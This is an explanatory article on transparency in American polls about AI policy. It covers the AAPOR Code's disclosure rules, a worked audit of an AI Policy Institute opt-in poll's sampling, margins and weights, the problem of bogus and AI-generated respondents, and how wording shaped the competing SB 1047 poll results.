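# Polling transparency for surveys on AI policy: question wording, samples, crosstabs and funders

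## Who publishes polls on AI policy, and what the AAPOR Code asks them to disclose

Polling transparency means publishing a poll's results with the information readers need to judge them: the questions, who answered them, what adjustments the pollster made and who paid for the poll. It matters most when the publisher wants something from the reader, as with many polls on AI policy. These polls ask a sample of Americans what government should do about AI, such as whether companies should have to test powerful models before release, or whether Congress should override state AI laws (preemption). The publishers then take the results to lawmakers as evidence of what their voters want.

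Groups on different sides of the AI policy debate publish polls. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), founded in 2023, regularly polls US voters so that, in its words, "governance decisions account for public priorities and concerns". The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also polls on AI, as do TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce. Academic pollsters, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, also ask about AI but are not promoting a bill.

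### The terms

A full poll release supports its headline result with two documents, a topline and a crosstab. The topline gives each question as the pollster asked it, with the overall percentage for each answer. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), for example, 86% agreed with the statement that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. The crosstab breaks each answer down by subgroup. In the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) from Verasight, a commercial polling firm, 51% of adults had heard of the AI model Claude, and the crosstab shows 59% for people under 30 and 49% for those aged 65 and over.

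The sponsor commissions the poll, and the original funder supplies the money if the sponsor does not. For example, when a foundation gives an advocacy group a grant to run a poll, the group is the sponsor and the foundation is the original funder. Disclosing the source of funds takes one line. The Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC run the AP-NORC Center, and the cover of its June 2026 topline (AP-NORC Center, 2026) lists both as the source of funds.

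In a probability sample, every person on a known list has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used a panel recruited this way to survey 1,330 adults about AI in February and March 2026. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, usually from online panels. AIPI used an opt-in sample for its June 2026 poll, with respondents from a supplier called Cint Exchange.

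Both kinds of sample over-represent some groups, so pollsters weight them, counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches known population figures. The Rainey Center, a policy organisation that also publishes AI polls, weights by 2024 presidential vote because many online panels contain too few Trump voters.

The margin of error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. Pollsters usually set it so that 95 out of 100 samples would give an estimate within that margin of the true figure. The margin is larger for smaller groups. For example, the AP-NORC poll had a margin of ±2.8 percentage points for all 3,040 adults and ±6.5 for the 456 who were neither Democrats nor Republicans. Weighting usually increases the margin too. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design multiply the variance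 of an estimate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for the June–July 2026 wave of its AI survey.

### Twelve items due at release

The usual American standard for what pollsters should disclose is *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). AAPOR is the professional body for pollsters and survey researchers and has just under 2,000 members. Its members amended the Code in June 2026, and 96% of those who voted approved the changes, according to AAPOR's *2025–2026 Annual Report* (2026). Section III of the Code lists twelve items that researchers must disclose when they release results, whether to the public or to a private client.

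One disclosure item in the AAPOR Code requires researchers to name the study's sponsor, whoever conducted it, and the original source of funding if that differs from the sponsor. An advocacy group's logo on the cover therefore gives only part of this information.

Three items cover what the pollster asked and how. Researchers must describe the general strategy (a survey, a focus group, an interview that AI helped to conduct) and the mode and languages of contact. They must also give the exact wording and presentation of any question whose results they report, with its answer options and instructions, and any earlier context that "might reasonably be expected to influence responses". For example, people may answer a question about preemption differently if it follows five questions about bioweapons, even if its wording is the same.

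The longest part of the list concerns who answered, and it takes up four items:

- The population, with the rules that define it. "Likely voters" is a category that each pollster constructs, so a reader needs the rule as well as the label.
- The sample. Researchers must state outright whether it is a probability sample, a non-probability sample, AI-generated, or a mixture. They name the supplier of any list or panel, explain how they recruited people, describe any quotas, and state whether they paid respondents. If a panel company withheld some of this, they must note that it is missing.
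- The dates of data collection.
- The number of human responses from each source, and, where it applies, the precision of the results.

The AAPOR Code asks researchers who use a probability sample to report the margin of error and discuss whether they adjusted it for the design effect. Researchers who use an opt-in sample may report a measure of precision only if they also describe in detail the statistical model behind it, including how they validated its assumptions, so a margin of error alone does not meet the Code. If they report no measure of precision, they must say so, state that the sample is non-probability, and explain what this may mean for conclusions about the wider population.

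Two items cover how researchers treated the data. Researchers have to describe each step of the weighting, the variables they used and the source of the population targets, or state that they did not weight. They also have to describe their quality checks or state that they made none. For example, Verasight (2026) reported in an April 2026 methods statement that it confirmed responses came from US internet addresses, looked for duplicates, and dropped anyone who finished in under 30% of the median time.

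The eleventh item is a general statement of limitations. Verasight's reads, in part, "Unmeasured error in this or any other survey may exist." A sentence like that probably satisfies the requirement, but it gives readers almost no information about the survey's limitations.

The last item, new in 2026, requires researchers who used AI to collect or process data to disclose which tasks it performed and how humans checked the output, or to state that they do not know. The draft that AAPOR circulated in March would also have required researchers to state explicitly when they had *not* used AI, according to AAPOR's *Proposed Revision of Code of Professional Ethics Summary* (2026), but the final text has no such rule. If a 2026 poll does not mention AI, the pollster may have used none or may have failed to disclose it.

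### What researchers owe on request

A second list covers what researchers must disclose within 30 days of a request. The most useful item for AI polls is the unweighted number of respondents behind any subgroup figure in the report. If a poll weights 60 respondents under age 30 to count as 150, the estimate for that group still rests on 60 people, which readers can't tell from the weighted table alone.

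The same list includes how the company recruits panel members, how many are active, how many invitations they receive in a month, and how long they stay. It also covers screening, including whether the survey used a router (software that steers volunteers to whichever survey has room for them), and enough information about who took part to calculate response or participation rates. Anyone who builds an index or statistical model from the answers must supply the specifications so that others can reproduce it.

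The Code's provisions on sharing the data itself are weaker. AAPOR members "share the expectation" that researchers will provide datasets on request for independent checking, after removing anything that could identify a respondent. Researchers may hold the data back for up to a year after publication to finish their own analysis. If the data will never be released, the people who commissioned the poll are obliged to explain why, which is one of the few obligations in the Code that fall on the client rather than the pollster.

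### What changed from the 2021 version

Members had last revised the Code in April 2021. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021) reproduces that version's requirements in a list of eleven items. The current Code keeps most of the wording, but researchers must now make a reasonable effort to put the disclosures where people can find them without searching through several documents or links. This change is short, but it will help ordinary readers.

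The AAPOR Code is now somewhat stricter about opt-in polls. The 2021 version listed the duty to name a sample's supplier only under probability samples, but that duty now applies to every sample. The statement that an opt-in poll offers no measure of precision is also new. Both changes matter for AI policy polling because advocacy groups often want numbers within days of a news event, and opt-in panels can deliver them that quickly.

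The remaining changes respond to AI. The amended definitions limit "participants" and "respondents" to human beings. Researchers who include AI-generated answers in a study must identify them, and should not use "poll", "survey" or similar terms for data created through AI. A study that mixes human and AI-generated answers can apparently still be called a survey, since the Code has a rule for describing mixed samples, but the description must make clear that not all the answers came from people.

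These definitions address confusion like that of March 2026, when a maternal health story on the news site Axios presented findings from a company called Aaru as the views of American adults. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* reports that Axios later added an editor's note identifying Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm". A language model had produced the answers, a technique known as silicon sampling. The technique is appealing because simulated respondents are far cheaper and faster than real ones, but the evidence that it works for policy questions is poor. Tangermann cites a 2025 paper from Northeastern University, which found silicon samples "generally not reliable substitutes for human respondents, especially in policy settings". He also cites a paper by the psychologist Jamie Cummins, which found that a few choices by the researcher running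 the simulation can drastically change how well the simulated answers match human ones.

The new Code would have guarded only partly against the Axios story. A researcher who follows it could not call Aaru's figures a poll and would have to explain how the model generated them. But the Code applies only to researchers, and a journalist can still drop the label. If that happens, the remedy is a separate promise in the Code that researchers will correct others' factual misrepresentations of their data.

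AAPOR has also dropped its fixed five-year review cycle for the Code and plans to review it more often, because AI is changing survey research too quickly for the old schedule (AAPOR, 2026).

### What the Code leaves out

The Code does not require pollsters to publish crosstabs or a full topline. They must publish the wording only of questions "from which results are reported", plus any earlier context that might have shaped the answers. Suppose a group asks voters thirty questions about AI and publishes, with exact wording, only the six whose answers it likes. It has met the wording requirement and can keep the other twenty-four private, unless any of them came earlier and plausibly influenced the published answers.

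In another part of the Code, members promise that the findings they report will be a balanced and accurate portrayal of the results. Someone who withheld twenty-four awkward answers would arguably break that promise, but a reader without the topline couldn't tell. Access to the dataset might reveal the missing questions, but getting it can take a year, and a bill may have passed or failed by then.

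The Code doesn't require pollsters to publish full crosstabs. A pollster who claims that Republicans favour some measure must disclose the number of Republicans in the sample within 30 days of a request, but need not publish the figures for Democrats or any other group the report leaves out. Section III also allows pollsters to charge for crosstabs. A poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* in May and June 2026 found that 27% thought human extinction from AI likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, directed readers who wanted the full crosstabs to a paid subscription.

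Releasing full toplines and crosstabs is a stricter norm than the Code, and some publishers of AI polls follow it. The AI Policy Institute released both with its June 2026 report, *The AI Safety Majority*. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) run to 82 pages and give the number of respondents at the head of each column, so nobody has to request that number and wait 30 days. The Rainey Center does much the same, offering a memo, toplines and crosstabs to download in Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*. This norm is arguably more useful to a legislator's office than several of the Code's twelve items, because it is the main protection against selective reporting.

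### The Transparency Initiative

AAPOR also runs a voluntary programme for organisations that pledge to disclose their methods routinely. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* page, an organisation applies by submitting two of its survey reports and signing an agreement certifying that the staff who release public reports know the rules. Two committee members review the application over about a month, and the applicant can fix problems and resubmit. Every two years the committee asks members for recent reports to recertify them. Membership has been free since 2017. The programme uses the Code's disclosure standards, currently the 2026 list.

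AAPOR states that it does not judge the "approach, quality or rigor" of a member's methods. An organisation with a weak sample can be a member in good standing if it describes the sample fully. The Code similarly bars individuals from citing AAPOR membership as evidence of professional competence.

The programme is small, so a pollster's absence from the member list is weak evidence against that pollster. It had 84 members in mid-2026, four of them new that year, and its committee completed 37 of the two-yearly reviews. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Spotlight* (2021) reported more than 90 members in April 2021.

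Among the firms that field AI polls, Verasight states that it is a member of the Initiative. AIPI's status is unclear and would have to be checked with AAPOR, because the institute's description of its own work mentions collaborations with leading polling firms but not the Initiative. Membership matters for AIPI because the institute has run some of its polls itself. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) names AIPI as the body that conducted an eight-state poll over web panels. When a sponsor hires a member firm only to collect the answers, the required information may still go unpublished. The firm must give it to the sponsor, but AAPOR accepts that the firm does not control whether the sponsor publishes it.

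### Whom the Code binds, and how complaints work

AAPOR's members pledge to follow the Code, though it is not law, and its preamble extends the expectation to all survey researchers. A trade association or advocacy group that buys a poll has made no such pledge, but when the research is for public release, AAPOR members must tell their clients about the disclosure standards and what the release should contain.

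Anyone may complain about a breach of the Code, even by a person or organisation outside AAPOR. Under AAPOR's procedures, last revised in May 2009, the complainant fills in and signs a form citing the relevant section, and attaches the available evidence. The Standards Chair has 45 days to decide, with the agreement of one colleague, whether official action is warranted. If the dispute is about disclosure, the Chair can ask the pollster for the missing information, such as the wording of a question, pass it to the complainant and recommend that the matter end there.

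If AAPOR's Council votes to investigate a serious case, the Standards Chair appoints a committee of three to five members, subject to the Council's approval. Only the Council and the committee know the members' names. The Council then decides on the committee's report, and the accused can ask for a hearing. AAPOR can censure members and non-members, publicly or privately, and can also suspend or end a member's membership. The deadlines are guidelines, and the proceedings are confidential. If the Council chooses a private censure, the complainant is told only that it has decided to take no public action, just as when it drops a case. A pollster with a clean public record at AAPOR may therefore have been censured privately.

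## Checking the sample, the margin of error and the crosstabs

Readers can learn little from a pollster's public record at AAPOR, so they have to check the poll itself. AIPI's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters is good for practice because readers can check its claims against the full toplines and crosstabs.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published the details of its survey in four places. The release page gives the sample size, dates and margin of error, but doesn't describe the methods. The topline and the crosstabs add the weighting variables and the full question wording, but describe the source of respondents only as "web panels". Only the 16-page report names the supplier, Cint Exchange, so someone who stopped at the topline would wrongly conclude that AIPI had withheld the name.

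### The poll against the Code's twelve items

| Item | What AIPI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A survey | Nothing |
| Sponsor, conductor, funder | AIPI designed and ran it | Whether anyone else supplied the money |
| Wording | Every question and answer option | Whether the order of options varied |
| Population | "U.S. likely voters" | The rule for "likely" |
| Sample | Opt-in panels, through Cint Exchange | The panels' names, any quotas, any payment |
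| Mode and language | Online | The language |
| Dates | 10–11 June 2026 | Nothing |
| Number and precision | 1,007 people, ±4.2 points | The model behind the margin |
| Weighting | Five variables | The source of the targets |
| Quality checks | Lower weights for people who failed attention checks | How many failed, and how much less they counted |
| Limitations | A note that subgroups have wider margins | A general statement |
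| Use of AI | Nothing | Whether AIPI used any |

AAPOR members had until 26 May to vote on the amended Code, according to AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters* (2026), and AIPI began its fieldwork about two weeks later. It would be harsh to fault a poll for missing rules that new, but AAPOR's 2021 version already required almost everything in the right-hand column, including the rule that defines the population, a description of any payment, the source of the weighting targets and a statement of limitations. The main exception is the item on AI. AIPI also met one of the new requirements by naming the supplier of an opt-in sample.

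The missing definition of "likely voter" is probably the most important gap. Some pollsters ask people how likely they are to vote, some rely on past voting, and some combine the two. AIPI's topline contains no question about whether respondents plan to vote in 2026, so AIPI either used a screening question it didn't publish or defined likely voters some other way.

Naming Cint also doesn't tell readers of AIPI's report which sites the 1,007 respondents came from, because Cint runs a marketplace where survey buyers reach other companies' panels. Cint's *Product release notes* (2025) mention reward sites such as Swagbucks and InboxDollars among the brands available through a single supplier. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gives somewhat more detail about a similar sample. It names three suppliers (Cint, Dynata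 and Prodege) and the firm that managed the fieldwork, and it gives the smallest and largest weights, 0.13 and 2.36.

### Working out the margin of error

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Pollsters usually quote its largest value, 0.98/√*n*, which occurs when *p* is 50%. For 1,007 people, that is 3.1 points.

AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.09 for a simple random sample of 1,007 people. It probably allowed for a design effect, since the margin grows with the square root of the design effect. Dividing 4.2 by 3.09 gives 1.36, and squaring that gives a design effect of about 1.85. The weighted poll would then be about as precise as a simple random sample of 544 people (1,007 divided by 1.85). AIPI doesn't publish the design effect, so this is an inference from a rounded number.

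Other polls of about 1,000 people report quite different margins. The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported ±5.2 points for 1,000 California voters in July 2024. A month later, the California Chamber of Commerce's poll on the same bill reported ±3.09 for 1,005 likely California voters (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reported ±3.9 for 1,023 people surveyed on 18 June, a week after the poll examined here.

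| Poll | Sample | Stated margin | Implied design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 355 |
| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | 1,005 | 3.09 | 1.0 | 1,005 |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 | 4.2 | 1.85 | 544 |
| AI Policy Institute, 18 June 2026 | 1,023 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 631 |

Of the two California polls, Rosenblatt's has the smaller margin of error, but that doesn't make it more accurate than AIPI's. Rosenblatt's figure equals 0.98/√1,005, or 3.09 points, so it includes no design effect. The memo doesn't mention weighting. Either the pollster didn't weight the sample, so nothing corrected for the groups that online samples miss, or the margin leaves out the uncertainty that weighting adds. Including a design effect is more honest, but it makes the reported margin larger.

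### Why an opt-in poll needs a model

All of these margins have a deeper problem. The formula measures the luck of a random draw, and these respondents volunteered.

To use the formula anyway, a pollster has to assume, roughly, that voters who join web panels hold the same views on AI as voters of the same gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote who don't. This modelling assumption may be wrong. People who take surveys online could easily be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours, or more worried about losing work to it. If their support for AI regulation were five points higher than that of otherwise similar voters, a sample of 10,000 with the same design effect would cut the margin of error to 1.3 points but leave the five-point error unchanged.

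This is why AAPOR requires an opt-in poll to have a validated model behind its margin of error. AIPI offers some validation. In 2023 it commissioned the polling company YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, and it reports that the results "tracked closely". But it doesn't give the results, and YouGov also recruits volunteers, so the comparison could miss any error that the two panels share. The comparison was also three years old by the time of this poll.

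The margin-of-error formula applies to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a topline covering 1,320 adults from a probability panel, surveyed between 16 June and 19 July 2026. It states the design effect (1.67) and the margin (±3.48 points), and readers can check the margin against the design effect, since 0.98 × √(1.67/1,320) is 3.49 points. The effective sample is about 790. Annenberg also prints the number of respondents beside every subgroup. The topline doesn't name the company that supplies the panel, though, and details of the weighting are in a separate report.

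A probability sample can go wrong too, because many of the people selected never answer and the pollster has to weight the results to compensate. But its margin of error at least measures the uncertainty from a random selection that took place.

### What the weights did

A mismatch in the crosstabs gives a clue about AIPI's weighting. Of the 1,006 people who answered question 5, 95% said they voted in the 2024 presidential election. Question 6 went only to those who said yes, but it has 823 respondents, only 82% of those who answered question 5.

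The gap comes from the weights. About 183 people, 18% of the sample, said they hadn't voted or weren't sure, and AIPI weighted them down to 5%. On average, each voter counts as 1.16 people and each non-voter as 0.27, so a voter's answers carry about four times the weight of a non-voter's. This may be a sensible way to make a general sample look like an electorate, but the undisclosed target for non-voters partly determines who the "likely voters" are.

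Race required large adjustments too. Hispanic respondents made up 5.5% of the sample and 11% of the weighted results, so each counts about double. Weighting reduced the share of Black respondents from 18% to 11%.

A common approximation of the design effect from weighting is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. By this formula, adjusting for turnout alone gives only about 1.12. The rest of the 1.85 presumably comes from race, education, age, candidate choice and the attention checks, but readers can't confirm this without the individual weights. Publishing the range of weights, as the Program for Public Consultation does, would help.

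### Reading the crosstabs

The AI Policy Institute's crosstabs list 55 Hispanic respondents. The narrow columns are easy to misread, but the race question identifies this one, since everyone in it chose "Hispanic or Latino/a". For 55 people, the margin of error is 13 points before weighting and 18 with the same design effect. If the result in this column is 50%, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 68%, even if the sample were random.

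In the same column, 37% oppose a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, against 14% of the whole sample. The 37% would be about 20 people if all respondents had equal weights. Hispanic voters may be more sceptical of the bill, or a few careless respondents may have moved the figure. AIPI sensibly leaves race out of its written findings, but a campaigner could still quote such a number from the file.

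AIPI emphasizes the party breakdown, which uses larger samples of 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. With the same design effect, each group has a margin of about 7 points, yet the release page prints the full-sample ±4.2 under its charts by party. Comparing two groups adds uncertainty because both figures can be off. On the "off switch" question, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed, and the margin on that five-point gap is about 7 points. The result is consistent with AIPI's heading, "Partisan differences are negligible", but also with a real gap of ten points.

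The crosstabs also contradict two statements in AIPI's report:

- AIPI writes that the widest partisan gap in the study is 11 points, on export controls. But 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, a gap of 17 points. Four other policy questions also have gaps wider than 11.
- AIPI writes that it tested some topics with "split-sample experiments", which normally means giving different wordings to randomly chosen parts of the sample. Yet between 1,005 and 1,007 people answered every policy question. As far as the published files show, everyone saw every version, so earlier versions could have influenced answers to later ones.

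These look like drafting mistakes, and neither changes the headline results. Readers can find them only because AIPI released the crosstabs.

### Bogus and AI-generated respondents

The arithmetic so far assumes that the 1,007 respondents were real people answering in good faith. Opt-in panels pay a small reward for each survey, and some respondents click through as many as they can without reading the questions.

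In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) measured the problem for the Pew Research Center in a sample of 11,114 adults from Cint's Lucid Marketplace. The sample is relevant here because Cint describes Cint Exchange as combining Lucid with its other services. However, the test dates from November 2024, and AIPI may have used different panels.

Mercer included four trap questions, to which the honest answer is almost certainly no. For example, 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist. Overall, 18% fell for at least one trap. A commercial screening service failed nearly half the sample, mostly over poor answers to an open-ended question. Nobody knows the true share of bogus respondents, but the gap between these two results gives some idea of the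 uncertainty.

Removing the people who fell for the traps helped. Before screening, 7% of the sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things. Afterwards 1% did. Inattentive people also tend to choose whichever option comes first, and this effect fell from an average of 7 points to 3. (AIPI's topline usually prints the lighter-touch option first. If respondents saw it in that order, the bias would have worked against the answers AIPI favours.)

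According to Mercer, standard checks for speed or repetitive answers miss most bogus respondents. Many attention checks do too, and they can also confuse honest people. AIPI doesn't disclose which checks it used, and it kept the respondents who failed them but gave their answers less weight.

Attention checks are even weaker against AI, because a language model processes every question in full and can pass nearly all the checks. Mercer classed 1% of the open-ended answers as probably AI-written, but that figure includes only answers in an obvious AI style, and the data are two years old. The financial incentive to cheat is strong. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of methods, estimated in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that someone running five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys. Cheating on Pew's own probability panel, where members take fewer than two surveys a month,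 would bring in about $22.

Bogus respondents alone are unlikely to have created the large majority in AIPI's headline figure, which has 86% agreeing that powerful AI should have an off switch. If 18% of the sample were bogus and all of them agreed, agreement among the genuine respondents would still be (86 − 18)/82, or 83%.

Subgroups are more vulnerable to bogus respondents than the full sample. These respondents disproportionately claim to be Hispanic or under 30, possibly because surveys often seek such people. In Mercer's sample they also tended to say they had voted for Trump, apparently because he had won. A poll that weights by 2024 vote uses those answers as if they were true, so its column of Trump voters may contain a disproportionate number of people who weren't reading the questions.

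AIPI's results by age deserve particular suspicion. AIPI calls age the widest demographic split in its study, with concern about AI rising from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the opposite pattern in its probability sample that summer, in which 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30% of those 65 and over.

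Those two questions differ, but the polls also disagree about local data centres, where their questions are more alike. In Annenberg's survey, 70% of the youngest group opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 57% of the oldest. When AIPI offered a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 49% of the youngest group chose the ban, compared with 65% of the oldest. All four age gaps are larger than chance would easily explain. The polls cover different populations (likely voters and all adults) and use different age bands, so bogus respondents may not be the reason they disagree. Still, a legislator shouldn't rely on AIPI's finding that young voters are less worried until another probability poll supports it.

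### A methods statement that would meet the Code

AIPI could fill most of the gaps in about a page. The journal *Public Opinion Quarterly* offers authors a template, *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements*. The statement below uses what AIPI has published, with square brackets marking the facts that only AIPI can supply. It leaves out the margin of error because keeping it would require describing and validating a model.

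> The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) sponsored this survey, wrote the questionnaire and ran the fieldwork. [Any other original source of funding, or a statement that there was none.]
>
> AIPI surveyed 1,007 US likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, in [language or languages]. AIPI counted people as likely voters if [rule, with the wording of any screening question].
>
> This is a non-probability sample. Respondents had volunteered for web panels, and AIPI reached them through Cint Exchange. [Names of the panels and how they recruit members, or a statement that Cint did not provide this. Any quotas.] Respondents [did or did not] receive payment. [Amount and form.]
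>
> The attached topline gives the wording and answer options of every question, in the order respondents saw them. [Confirmation of this, any instructions or unpublished questions, and whether the order of options varied.]
>
> AIPI weighted the results by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, with targets from [source and year for each, including the target for non-voters]. AIPI calculated the weights by [method]. They ranged from [smallest] to [largest].
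>
> The survey included [number] attention checks. [Number] people failed at least one, and AIPI reduced their weights by [amount]. [Any checks for duplicate, rushed or automated responses, and any exclusions or imputed answers.]
>
> AIPI does not report a margin of error, because respondents selected themselves. People who join web panels may think differently about AI from other voters, and weighting may not correct for this. The results may therefore not match the views of all likely voters. The sample includes 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents or others. It includes only 55 Hispanic respondents, too few for reliable separate results.
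>
> Like all surveys, this one contains error that AIPI cannot measure, including error from question wording and from careless or dishonest answers.
>
> AIPI [did or did not] use AI to collect or process the data. [If it did, the tasks, how staff checked the output and the limitations of the tools.]

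## Judging the question wording

A poll with a sound sample and a complete methods statement can still mislead, because the result depends on what the pollster asked. In the summer of 2024, two polls taken a month apart each surveyed about 1,000 Californians on SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans. The first found 59% in favour and 20% against, while the second found 28% in favour and 46% against.

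### Two descriptions of one bill

AIPI ran the first poll on 9 July, and its topline is available as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Rosenblatt conducted the second from 9 to 12 August, and the California Chamber of Commerce published it.

| | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests, and makes developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Creates a state agency to decide how companies develop AI, and could fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "state bureaucrats" |
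| Argument for | Powerful AI could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons | None |
| Argument against | Supporters are fear mongering, and the bill would create red tape, drive companies away and hit small and open-source developers hardest | "Burdensome regulations" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California |
| Support | 59% | 28% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% |
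| Not sure (AIPI) or neutral (Chamber) | 22% | 26% |

The Chamber's respondents had also read in the previous question that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

The sentence about startups is the hardest to defend. Garrison Lovely, who covered the poll for The American Prospect, pointed out that the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training, which was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. The attorney general could sue a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety if the developer had ignored its own safety plan or written one that fell short of industry best practice.

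Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, told Lovely that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. That is partly fair, since the bill did contain penalties. The question's mention of a new agency also had some basis, as AIPI's July poll asked separately about a "Frontier Model Division" to oversee compliance (53% supported it and 13% opposed it). But neither point explains why the Chamber told voters that the penalties would fall on small startups.

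The Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes, without publishing the full results. According to Lovely, it published them that afternoon or evening. Until then, the public had the 46% figure but not the question wording, which the AAPOR Code requires to be disclosed when results are released.

### Was it a push poll?

State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the Chamber's item "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Pollsters use the term "push poll" more narrowly. AAPOR (2022) describes a push poll as telemarketing disguised as research. Callers ring many voters, often thousands, and ask one or a few questions that run down a candidate or a cause. They hide who they work for, and they aim to change votes rather than count answers.

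A message test is a real survey that campaigns use to find out which arguments work. AAPOR expects it to have more than a few questions, collect demographic details, usually mention both sides, and use a random sample of roughly 400 to 1,500 people. A leading question, which pushes respondents towards one answer, can appear in any kind of survey.

By these standards the Chamber's poll was not a push poll. Rosenblatt interviewed 1,005 people, far too few to sway an electorate, put his firm's name on the memo and reported the answers. The poll does lack two of AAPOR's marks of a legitimate survey. Its question on the bill presented only one side, and its respondents answered online with no sign of a random draw. The sampling proves little today, because AAPOR wrote the statement in 2007 with telephone calls in mind, and Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) report in *What Does the Public Think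 About AI?* that only 18% of 112 studies in a database of AI surveys used probability samples.

The Chamber's question is better described as a message test whose result was reported as public opinion. The text of Rosenblatt's memo partly acknowledges this by stating that voters opposed the bill "when presented information" about it, but the heading above omits that condition. AAPOR holds message tests to the same standard as other polls, including whether they contain false or misleading statements, and the sentence about startups fails that standard on any ordinary reading. The Insights Association, a trade body for researchers, is more lenient and accepts that serious polls can include "push" questions with "explosive or even incorrect information" without becoming campaign advocacy.

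### A question both sides helped to write

AIPI's wording had critics too. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that AIPI's question was much fairer than the Chamber's, but people could argue about which points it should have included. The July version left the new regulator out of its description of the bill. Part of the case it gave for opponents was an accusation of fear mongering, which is more of an insult than a reason.

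AIPI responded by writing a new poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* covers 1,018 likely California voters surveyed on 13 and 14 September 2024. The new question mentioned the state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It put the opponents' argument first, which was that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI. Of those surveyed, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

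The bill's 37-point lead shrank to 26 points and then 15 in two later questions. After more arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the question named prominent backers and critics, the split was 48% to 33%.

Some of that fall may come from the change of task, since people were now choosing between the bill's backers and its critics instead of judging the bill itself. The names probably also mattered. The critics included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, both Democrats, while the backers included Elon Musk. Democratic support fell from 68% on the first question to 50% on the one with names, while Republican support fell only from 53% to 47%. An opponent of the bill could fairly conclude that many people supported it but not firmly.

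Joint drafting makes it hard for either author to complain later that the description was slanted. Here it also added facts that AIPI's July question had omitted, and support held up. But Ball was only one critic, AIPI still chose the headline, and the opening question tested an argument about open-source AI, not the Chamber's argument about jobs.

Careful wording also can't separate a settled opinion from one formed seconds earlier. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill straight after reading about it. When the same people were asked how their state representatives should vote, only 47% wanted a vote in favour, 15% wanted a vote against and 38% weren't sure. Three questions later, 60% said the bill was "just right" in how aggressively it regulated AI, but the published answers to that question don't include "not sure".

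### The option that lost

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute offered voters three policies, two at a time: no regulation of AI systems, mandatory guardrails for the most advanced models, and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than today's systems.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% to 66% |

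A campaigner could truthfully report that either 63% or 21% of voters prefer a ban. The results are consistent because voters as a whole rank guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. Much of the 63% therefore reflects opposition to having no regulation. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports similar support, 67%, for a pause "until stronger regulations are in place", but its question offered no other policy.

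AIPI's questions on data centres follow the same pattern. Voters preferred keeping new data centres out of their community to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, voters preferred the alternative by 47% to 38%. The relevant pair for a legislator is the one that matches the choice before the legislature, so the 63% figure is irrelevant if the alternative to a moratorium is a testing bill.

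Sometimes a headline omits an answer option that the poll included. Dreksler and colleagues give an example from Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% thought risks and benefits were equal. A headline with only the first two figures would suggest that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but would leave out the largest group.

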